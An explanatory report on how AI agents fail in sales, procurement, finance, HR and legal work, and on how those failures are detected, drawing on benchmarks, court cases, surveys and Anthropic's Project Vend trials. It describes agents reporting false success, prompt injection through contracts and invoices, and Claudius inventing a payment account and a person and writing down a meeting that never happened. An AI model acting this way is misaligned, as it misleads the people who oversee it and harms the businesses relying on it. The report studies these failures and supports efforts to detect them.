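# Failures of AI agents in sales, procurement, finance, HR and legal work, and how they are detected

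## What business agents do, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. An agent can read a company's travel policy, find an employee's expense claim, approve it and change the balance in the accounts, whereas a chatbot can explain the policy but not act on it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. A tool call is a request that the agent sends to another program, such as to look up a supplier or change a record. Many tool calls reach a system of record, which is a database that the company treats as authoritative, such as its ledger, customer list or personnel files.

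Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion that were scaling agents in some part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. The figures for single departments are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 8% for marketing and sales, 7% for human resources, and 5% each for legal and compliance work, corporate finance, and supply chains. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use during 2025 and found that 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

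In sales, agents answer customers, look up accounts and help sales staff with customer care. In procurement, they compare suppliers and draft purchase orders. In finance, they match payments to invoices, process reimbursements and look for unusual ledger entries. In human resources, they screen job applicants and handle employee requests. In legal departments, they review contracts and check proposed deals against company policy.

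### One purchase request, step by step

Suppose a team leader writes to a procurement agent asking for twenty laptops for the new starters by the end of the month, from the usual supplier. The steps here roughly follow a similar scenario in *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026).

The agent first reads the request and extracts the requester, the amount, the category and the urgency. If the request refers to "our usual supplier" without giving a name, the agent has to work out which supplier is meant, and a plausible interpretation can be wrong. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs of three open models by hand. When asked about orders with inactive status, one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes counted every order whose status was not "active".

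Next the agent looks up the supplier and the remaining budget. A query can run without an error and still return only part of the data because a condition linking two tables is missing. It can also use the wrong kind of identifier, such as a billing number where the database expects a service number. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists both among the typical failures of agents that query company databases. Sometimes the record does not exist. In Roig's runs, DeepSeek V3.1 would search for a named company, find that it was absent, and use the figures of a company with a similar name instead. The model's success rate on that set of questions averaged 53%, and rose to 88% on a version with two added sentences instructing it to examine the database first and to answer zero if the company was missing.

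The agent then drafts the order, filling in the supplier number, quantity, price, delivery address and cost centre. It can get the arithmetic wrong even when it has found the right data. In 10 of 30 runs on another of Roig's tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied a base price by a column that already held the revenue. Agents can also make mistakes when filling in the form. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in a simulated organisation and found many cases in which an agent picked the right tool but then entered a wrong category or put a person in the wrong field.

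If the order exceeds a spending limit, the agent should pause and ask a human for approval. It may skip this step, or it may get the approval but store it without the approver's identity or the budget figures at the time, so nobody can later show that the approval was valid. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a rule can also block too much, as when a crude ban on suppliers outside the catalogue stops a legitimate emergency purchase. The approver usually sees the agent's summary of the order, which can leave out the detail that would have led to a refusal, and no rule removes this weakness.

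Once the order is approved, the agent writes it to the database and sends it. If the supplier record is outdated, the agent can send a correctly formatted order to a firm no longer on the approved list. Yu and colleagues describe another recurring error at this stage, in which an agent that should update an existing record searches with the wrong identifier, finds nothing, and creates a new record. In the laptop example, that could mean two orders totaling forty laptops.

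The agent's last step is to report to the team leader. It may say that the laptops are on their way when no order exists. Agents also sometimes complete the work correctly but report it wrongly or not at all. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks. Excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs on the longest chains left the database in the correct state and failed only because the final answer was wrong, incomplete or missing. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the test environments, so the 77% may not be typical.

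A failure often becomes visible many steps after it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies three engineering terms to agents. A fault is a possible cause, an error is a deviation in the state of the system, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the purchase example, the outdated supplier record is a fault, the wrong supplier number in the draft is an error, and the order sent to an unapproved firm is a failure. In 95 failed runs, the median fault entered after 18% of the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the agents' own inputs or messages contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, and most were research questions rather than business tasks, but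 the pattern fits the purchase example well.

### Six types of failure

An unverified statement is a claim that an agent passes on without checking it against any record. For example, a support agent makes one when it promises a refund without consulting the refund policy, even if the policy allows the refund.

An omission is something the task required but the agent left out, such as a contract clause missing from its review or a hand-over to another department that never happened. An unexplained flag marks an invoice or ledger entry as suspicious without giving a reason an accountant could act on. A biased score changes with a personal attribute that should not affect it, as when the same CV scores lower under a different name.

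The remaining two types of failure concern the records. A wrong write is an incorrect change to a system of record, such as a duplicate order, a false amount, or a payment booked to the wrong account. A false success is a report that a task is done when the records show it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false success rates between 13% and 89%, depending on the model. One run can contain several types of failure. For example, an agent that creates a duplicate order and then reports that it updated the original has produced both a wrong write and a false success.

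Some failures are visible, such as a crash, an error message or a refusal by the agent. These waste time, but somebody knows about them. A silent failure produces no such sign, and most of the failures in the purchase example are silent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of silent failures in one agent system in production use, where the best detector was a human who read the output. Thousands of software tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% of them from recurring.

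An order can fail because of the model, the data, the agent's permissions or its instructions. The model may have invented a supplier number, the supplier list may have been out of date, the agent may have had no access to the budget or far more access than it needed, or the instructions may not have said what to do when a supplier is missing. Each cause needs a different remedy, and replacing the model helps only with the first, or at best makes the others less likely. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 1,196 failures from public software projects on GitHub by responsibility. It attributes 51.7% to the agent's behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions such as an unavailable service, and 0.8% to both together. These failures come from developers' problem reports, not company incidents, so the nearly even split may not carry over to a finance department. Still, a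 study that looked only at the model would miss many of the causes.

### Documents that carry instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it processes as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. A contract, invoice or CV can therefore contain instructions meant for the agent rather than a human reader, and the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and it may lead the agent to score an applicant higher, fail to mention a clause, or pay the wrong account.

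Prompt injection is hard to classify as a failure of either the model or the data, because the document is malicious and the agent wrongly trusts it. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a company needs injected content to gain no authority over the agent's actions. For example, the agent can read an invoice to learn what a supplier is requesting, but the invoice's text should not determine whether the company pays.

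### How to measure a detector

Several later sections report how well a system finds missed contract clauses, ledger errors or failed runs. Suppose a finance agent checks 1,000 invoices, of which 50 have a real problem.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real problems that the agent fails to report, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 60 of 950, or about 6%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 40 of 100, or 40%.

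Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If only 5 of the 1,000 invoices were bad and the agent kept the same miss rate and false alarm rate, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 63 false alarms. Precision would fall to 6%, and the accountant reviewing the flags would soon start ignoring them. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when problems are rare, because an agent that flagged nothing would classify 995 of the 1,000 invoices correctly.

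Many detectors give each item a score and let the user decide what score should trigger a review. Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random failure above a random success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision when failures are rare.

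### Why long tasks fail more often

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent with a 98% success rate per step would therefore complete a twenty-step task about 67% of the time, failing about one in three, and a fifty-step task about 36% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99% would increase the agent's success rate on the twenty-step task to about 82%.

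This is ordinary compounding. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separate it from two other reasons agents fail at long tasks. The individual steps may be harder, or earlier work may make later work harder, as when a wrong supplier number stays in the agent's notes and turns up in everything that follows. They propose using the product of the steps' success rates as a baseline. An agent that completes single repairs to a program 80% of the time should complete four independent repairs 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it manages only 10%, compounding alone does not explain the result. They express the gap as the natural logarithm of expected over observed success, here about 1.41. Zero means the agent matched the baseline, and a negative value means it did better.

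Both kinds of departure occur. Wan and colleagues found agents doing much better than the baseline. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, so the baseline predicts that it would pass about 35% of twenty-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass even if some intermediate results were wrong. The rest probably comes from failures clustering in some runs. Suppose that 90% of runs have no errors and that in the other 10% each step fails one time in five. Average reliability per step is 98%, but about 90% of twenty-step tasks succeed, compared with 67% if failures were independent.

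In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report the opposite for some open models. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, from which they predicted it would pass 33.0% of long ones, but it passed 22.2%. They predicted that Mistral Nemo would pass 28.6% of medium-length tasks, and it passed 12.1%. They attribute these gaps to agents tending to persist in a mistake once they have made it. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks were not chains of the short ones. Still, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a decline within single long runs, from 58% of steps correct in the first third to 44% in the last.

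The 67% is therefore a starting point, not a forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) likewise treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. A company that wants to know how often its purchasing agent will succeed has to test whole purchases, each more than once. The 19 models tested by Wan and colleagues each passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 42% to 86% all five times. The at-least-once figure overstates how reliable an agent would be when sending real orders, because it would not get five attempts at each one.

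### What each kind of evidence can answer

The mix of failures depends on where the reports come from. Li and colleagues compared their GitHub reports with 397 failures described in research papers. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub reports and 2.8% of the failures in the papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in the papers. Neither collection measures how often failures occur in a working company.

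Court rulings and company reports show that a failure happened and sometimes what it cost, but not how often failures happen, because most never become public. Surveys can cover many firms and describe how they build and check their agents, but they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit, and silent failures are hard to notice. Live trials, in which agents deal with real customers and real money, can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but they usually cover one business and a few models.

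Measuring failure rates requires ground truth, the correct answer or final state against which to judge a run, and simulated companies provide it. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 75 employees and separate records for finance, legal affairs, procurement and other functions. Every task starts from a fresh copy of the data, and the agent passes only if both its reply and the final database are correct. Comparing the final database with the state it should be in is called a state check, and it can expose a false success that a reader of the agent's final message would accept. The simulation is less realistic than a real company because its records are synthetic and its tasks are limited to those the designers could grade.

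Tests on contracts and ledgers are narrower. They count the known clauses or planted errors an agent misses and the false alarms it raises. To test for bias, researchers submit two applications that differ only in a personal attribute and compare the scores (a matched-pair test). This can show that the attribute changes the score, but not whether either score predicts good work. To test detectors, researchers take runs whose outcome is already known and measure how well a program, a human reviewer or an LLM judge (a language model that grades the work of another) picks out the failures.

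## Failures reported by courts, companies and surveys

Companies seldom disclose their own failures. The most detailed public accounts come from disputes in which one side had to hand over documents, so they cover mistakes that reached a customer, a client or a judge.

### A wrong refund rule on an airline's website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after the trip. Moffatt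 bought two one-way tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which brought the mistake to the airline's attention. On 8 February, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, a representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. It is not publicly known how many other passengers got the same answer.

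Air Canada still refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. On 14 February 2024 he awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The fares itemised in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so the award is C$20 short.

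The chatbot may not have been a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its answer was still unverified, and companies worry about the same failure in newer systems. The chatbot could not pay refunds, so the harm was limited to a false promise. An agent with access to the payment system could have paid Moffatt against the airline's policy, and an accountant might have been the first to notice. The tribunal did not have to consider that situation, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

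### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media.

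Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist sent it a list of suspect works on 22 August, seven weeks after the report was delivered. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them appeared on five pages of the report. Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law, so the false titles would have looked right to most readers. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real journal article by Terry Carney.

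Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two publishing tasks. They entered the full source list and the draft citations and asked for completed citations in the required style. They also entered a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. Both tasks look clerical, which probably helps explain why errors went unnoticed. A model given half a reference can fill in a plausible title and return a neatly formatted citation. Staff reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

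The department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, but it had not heard about the use of AI for citations. In a letter dated 8 September, the deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had apologised immediately for the errors but had never told the department that AI caused them, despite assuring the Department of Finance that it had. She demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive, which put the original contract at about A$440,000, so Deloitte returned a little over a fifth of it.

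Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are hard to reconcile. Its September letter described a review in line with company training and policy, but in a written apology Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By Deloitte's description to the department, the disclosure it added to the corrected report covered the agreed code-analysis tool but not the tools that had produced the false citations. A reader of that disclosure would learn that Deloitte had used AI but could easily look for errors in the wrong place.

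Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Correcting the report took much longer than discovering the errors. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the new version on 3 October 2025, then replaced it on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported false citations in a second Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

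### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings offer many more cases, because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Most of these falsehoods are invented precedents, but the database also covers false quotations and real cases that do not support the argument. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that Charlotin describes as a judgment call. He too has an interest in the subject, since he has built an automatic reference checker based on the database and offers demonstrations of it.

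The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it and counted the entries. It had held about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so the total tripled in less than ten months. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, but some may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations they would once have trusted, and from more people sending cases to Charlotin.

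Many of the 2,184 entries do not involve a punished lawyer. In Vaquill's breakdown of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The number of lawyer entries rose steeply, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

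Courtready, an access-to-justice organisation, also counted Canadian decisions. It recorded 7 in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents*. The total of 168 is close to the 173 Canadian cases that Charlotin listed in June 2026, but the two counts are not fully independent, because Charlotin credits Courtready as the source of at least one Canadian entry.

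Some courts now hold law firms responsible as well as individual lawyers. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge in Arizona made two lawyers and their firms jointly liable for the other side's legal fees over at least 16 fake citations and quotes in an employment case, according to Law360's *Employment Lawyers, Firms On Hook For Attorney Fees After Fake Citations, Quotes* (2026). UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case called Rivera, in which a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising before it for three months and disqualified him and his firm from the case.

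Clients can be harmed as well. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts how he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. While the court was considering sanctions, he filed two more papers with false citations. On 5 February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported him.

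The three rounds of AI review matter because companies often propose a second model as a check on the first. A lawyer in Louisiana similarly relied on AI correction. After a law clerk caught fabricated quotes in a first draft, he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotes that were either missing from the original rulings or misrepresented. The clerk had detected the problem, but the lawyer gave the draft back to the system that had caused it, and nobody opened the cited rulings.

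Human reviewers let errors through for a different reason, which is that each could assume somebody else had checked. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm of roughly 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the partner had put ChatGPT's text into a brief knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The firm had earlier required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief, but had since replaced that rule with an instruction to review the output meticulously. The lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 citations was false. Opposing lawyers then identified fourteen instances in which the cited cases did not support the brief's claims.

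Opposing lawyers also caught the errors in a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, filed in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the firm apologised to the judge on 18 April. The firm's list of the errors ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. The errors were caught within nine days, faster than in the Deloitte case, mainly because opposing lawyers read a motion closely, want to find fault with it and have access to every case it cites.

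That protection is weaker when the decision-maker makes the error. Charlotin's entries for spring 2026 include a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities. In another entry, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order after fabricated citations appeared in the case, which Charlotin attributes to both the prosecutor and the judge.

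### Chatbots and drafting tools rather than agents

Air Canada's system answered questions, Deloitte's tools formatted text, and the lawyers used chatbots or legal research products to prepare documents that they filed themselves. None of these cases involved an agent that changed a company's records. In each of the Deloitte and court cases, a person could have stopped the error before the output was used. If an agent sends orders itself, no one has that chance unless the company adds an approval step.

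Legal research products come closest to agents, because many of them search a database before answering. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which such products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Of the entries involving American lawyers that Vaquill counted, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

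Those numbers cannot show which kind of tool is safer. The Straits Times article infers from Charlotin's data that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, which may be true. However, ChatGPT would also top the list if it were equally reliable but had more users. In addition, 466 of the 587 entries list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A comparison would need the number of filings prepared with each tool, including those without errors.

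Equally detailed public documents about agents in purchasing or accounting, from 2026 or earlier, are hard to find. A company can correct a duplicate order or a payment booked to the wrong account internally, often without anyone outside learning of it. Rejected job applicants have a reason to go to court, which is why lawsuits over hiring software exist, but a supplier has much less reason to complain about an order for forty laptops instead of twenty.

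### A survey of companies that withdrew agents

Surveys can reveal failures that never reach court. Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging, voice and email services, commissioned a survey on AI agents in customer communications. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel provider recruited 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all from organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey ran in January 2026 and excluded organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

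The survey's main result, which Sinch (2026) announced on 13 May, is that 74% of respondents had rolled back or shut down a live agent because of what the company calls a governance failure. In July, Sinch's *60% of executives are confident their AI programs are succeeding* (2026) added that 60% of top executives were very confident in their organisation's AI programmes, compared with 43% of the directors and managers who ran them. This gap may make the survey less reliable, because a third of its respondents were top executives, who may not hear about every failure.

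Published accounts differ on what the 74% is a share of. Sinch's announcement refers to enterprises in general, while CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* refers to those that had put an agent into use. CXM also reports that 62% of organisations had agents live at the time. If both percentages covered everyone in the survey, at least 12% of organisations must have withdrawn an agent and had none running when they answered. That is possible, but CXM's reading seems more natural, and it would mean that the share of all respondents with a rollback was lower than 74%.

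The survey counts organisations that have ever withdrawn an agent, so on either reading, the 74% does not mean that three-quarters of agents fail. A large organisation may run many agents. If each agent independently had a 10% chance of being withdrawn, an organisation with thirteen agents would have about a 75% chance of withdrawing at least one (1 − 0.9¹³), while an organisation with one agent would have a 10% chance. The 74% is compatible with very different failure rates unless the number of agents per organisation is known.

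The same problem affects the survey's most surprising result, that the share of organisations with a rollback rose to 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature. According to CXM, Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these organisations catch failures that others miss. That is plausible, and it would mean that a low rollback rate can be a sign of undetected failures. But organisations with mature guardrails may run more agents, or may have built the guardrails in response to a rollback. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

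Rollbacks are also hard to interpret, because a company may roll back an agent after months of unnoticed harm or switch it off as planned after spotting a problem on the first day. Sinch did not ask auditors to examine the incidents. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), its brochure for North American customers, attributes the incidents to weaknesses in communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells, so the company has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. The panel provider recruited respondents without Sinch's involvement, which reduces one source of bias, but the choice of questions and the interpretation of the answers could still introduce bias.

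It is also unclear how many of these systems were agents in the strict sense. According to a report by Infobip, another communications company, cited by CXM, half of enterprises have deployed agentic AI, but most of those deployments handle simple jobs such as reminders, notifications and identity checks. Only 15% had automated returns and refunds, where an agent would need to check a policy and change a record. The Sinch results therefore probably reflect customer-facing chat and messaging more than agents that keep accounts or place orders.

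### Why the figures on hallucination clash

Data exposure was the leading cause of rollbacks in Sinch's survey, named by nearly a third of organisations. Hallucination or brand risk came next at 22%, and 16% could not work out what had gone wrong, according to CX Dive. In ChatSee's count of over 10,000 incidents, hallucination made up under 10% of failures, which appears to contradict the survey.

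ChatSee's figure is a share of failures, whereas Sinch's is a share of organisations, each naming what led it to withdraw an agent. Suppose a company records 1,000 failures in a year. In 900 the agent loses track of a conversation or fails to pass it to a human, in 80 it invents something, and in 20 it reveals personal data. The company tolerates the 900 but withdraws the agent after it promises a customer a refund that does not exist. Hallucination accounts for only 8% of this company's failures, but it is the cause the company would name in a survey of rollbacks.

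So hallucination can be uncommon among failures and still rank high among reasons for switching an agent off. The categories also differ, since Sinch combines hallucination with brand risk, which could include an offensive but accurate reply. Charlotin's database gives a third figure, close to 100%, because it collects cases of invented material. None of the three figures measures how likely an agent is to hallucinate in its next conversation.

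The ranking does help a company decide which failures to address first. A company that wants fewer failures should start with the most frequent kind. If it mainly wants to avoid withdrawing the agent, it should start with false promises and failures involving personal data, even if they make up a small part of its error log.

The share of organisations that could not diagnose the failure, 16%, may be the most useful figure for anyone choosing how to monitor an agent. These organisations saw that something was wrong and took the agent offline, but could not work out why it had failed.

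### How teams with working agents check them

Pan and colleagues instead studied how teams get agents into use successfully. From April to November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, which are the source of the 86 deployed or pilot systems mentioned earlier. They recruited people through events connected with the University of California at Berkeley, a meetup on agents in production, and professional and social networks. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Both companies helped fund the research, as did Amazon, Google, SAP and others that build or sell AI systems.

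The study's most quoted result on checking is that 74% of deployed systems rely on human evaluation. This figure is unrelated to Sinch's 74% and is based on 31 answers, since every question was optional. About 23 systems therefore used human evaluation, 16 used an LLM judge and 13 used fixed rules, and many used more than one method. A few different answers would change the percentages noticeably. The interviews are consistent with the survey result, though, since every team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of the output. Some teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

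If people review only the answers that the judge grades with low confidence, they will never find the errors in the answers it grades with high confidence. The random sample includes some of the high-confidence answers, so the team can estimate how many errors the judge misses. Court records and surveys of managers cannot provide that estimate.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams tested their agents without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Seven teams said gaps in test coverage forced them to depend on expert review while they built their own tests. One insurance team could learn of some errors only through later financial losses or delays in patient approvals. In such a business, an agent can repeat a mistake for a long time because each case looks like a success until a loss or delay appears.

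Several teams limited the harm agents could do instead of trying to detect every error. They gave agents read-only access to data, tested changes in an isolated copy of the system, or kept agents for internal use, where staff could correct them. These limits help explain how agents can be widely used while reliability remains their builders' main difficulty. The study provides limited evidence about failure, because teams whose agents had failed outright were unlikely to be in the sample. Pan and colleagues also caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

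In their survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, which may be one reason data exposure tops Sinch's list. An agent with that access can reveal a customer's real details, and a check that compares its statements with the records would miss the leak because every statement would be correct.

### Failures that outsiders never see

A failure enters the public record only if someone notices it, has a reason to complain and can prove it. Moffatt had lost money and kept a screenshot, Rudge knew the literature that Deloitte claimed to cite, and opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes. It is also unusually easy to prove that a reference was invented, since anyone can look up the book or judgment and find that it does not exist.

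Differences in visibility can distort how common each failure appears. For example, if agents invented 1,000 references and made 1,000 wrong ledger entries, and outsiders discovered 20% of the invented references but only 1% of the ledger errors, the public record would contain 200 cases of the first and 10 of the second. Invented references would appear twenty times as common, although the two failures were equally frequent. Collecting more cases in the same way would not help, because the ratio would stay at twenty to one.

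The detection times have the same selection bias. Detection took nine days for Sullivan & Cromwell, seven weeks for Deloitte and three months for Air Canada, but these figures cover only errors that somebody eventually found. Errors that remain hidden have no detection time, so any average of the known cases is too short.

No public source counts all the runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports. Charlotin's 2,184 cases would be alarming out of 10,000 AI-assisted court filings, but much less so out of ten million. A company could estimate its own agent's failure rate by checking a random sample of runs against its records, whether or not anyone had complained.

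## Live trials in which an agent ran a small business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop and a café. Most of the customers, staff and money were real, and researchers kept the conversation logs. As a result, mistakes that an ordinary company would correct quietly became public, often with details of who noticed them.

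### An office shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

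Claudius was quick to find suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid. The failure showed in the accounts, where the purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value.

Customers also talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. If everyone bought similar amounts, that discount cut the average price by almost a quarter. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

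For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented on the payment app Venmo. Anthropic does not report who noticed. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. That mistake would not appear in the financial records, because no sale took place, but anyone reading the messages could see it.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. A real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, and Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, until Anthropic staff objected. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had not taken place, so an auditor who relied on the notes would have found a false explanation of the episode.

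### Newer models, more tools and a supervising agent

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a stock system that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius could also set itself reminders and send customers payment links so that they paid before it ordered. It still could not make payments itself, so a human had to check each purchase.

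Two other agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the "chief executive", set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, while Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

The agents remained easy to talk into bad deals. One engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and the two sides would settle any difference from the market price. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

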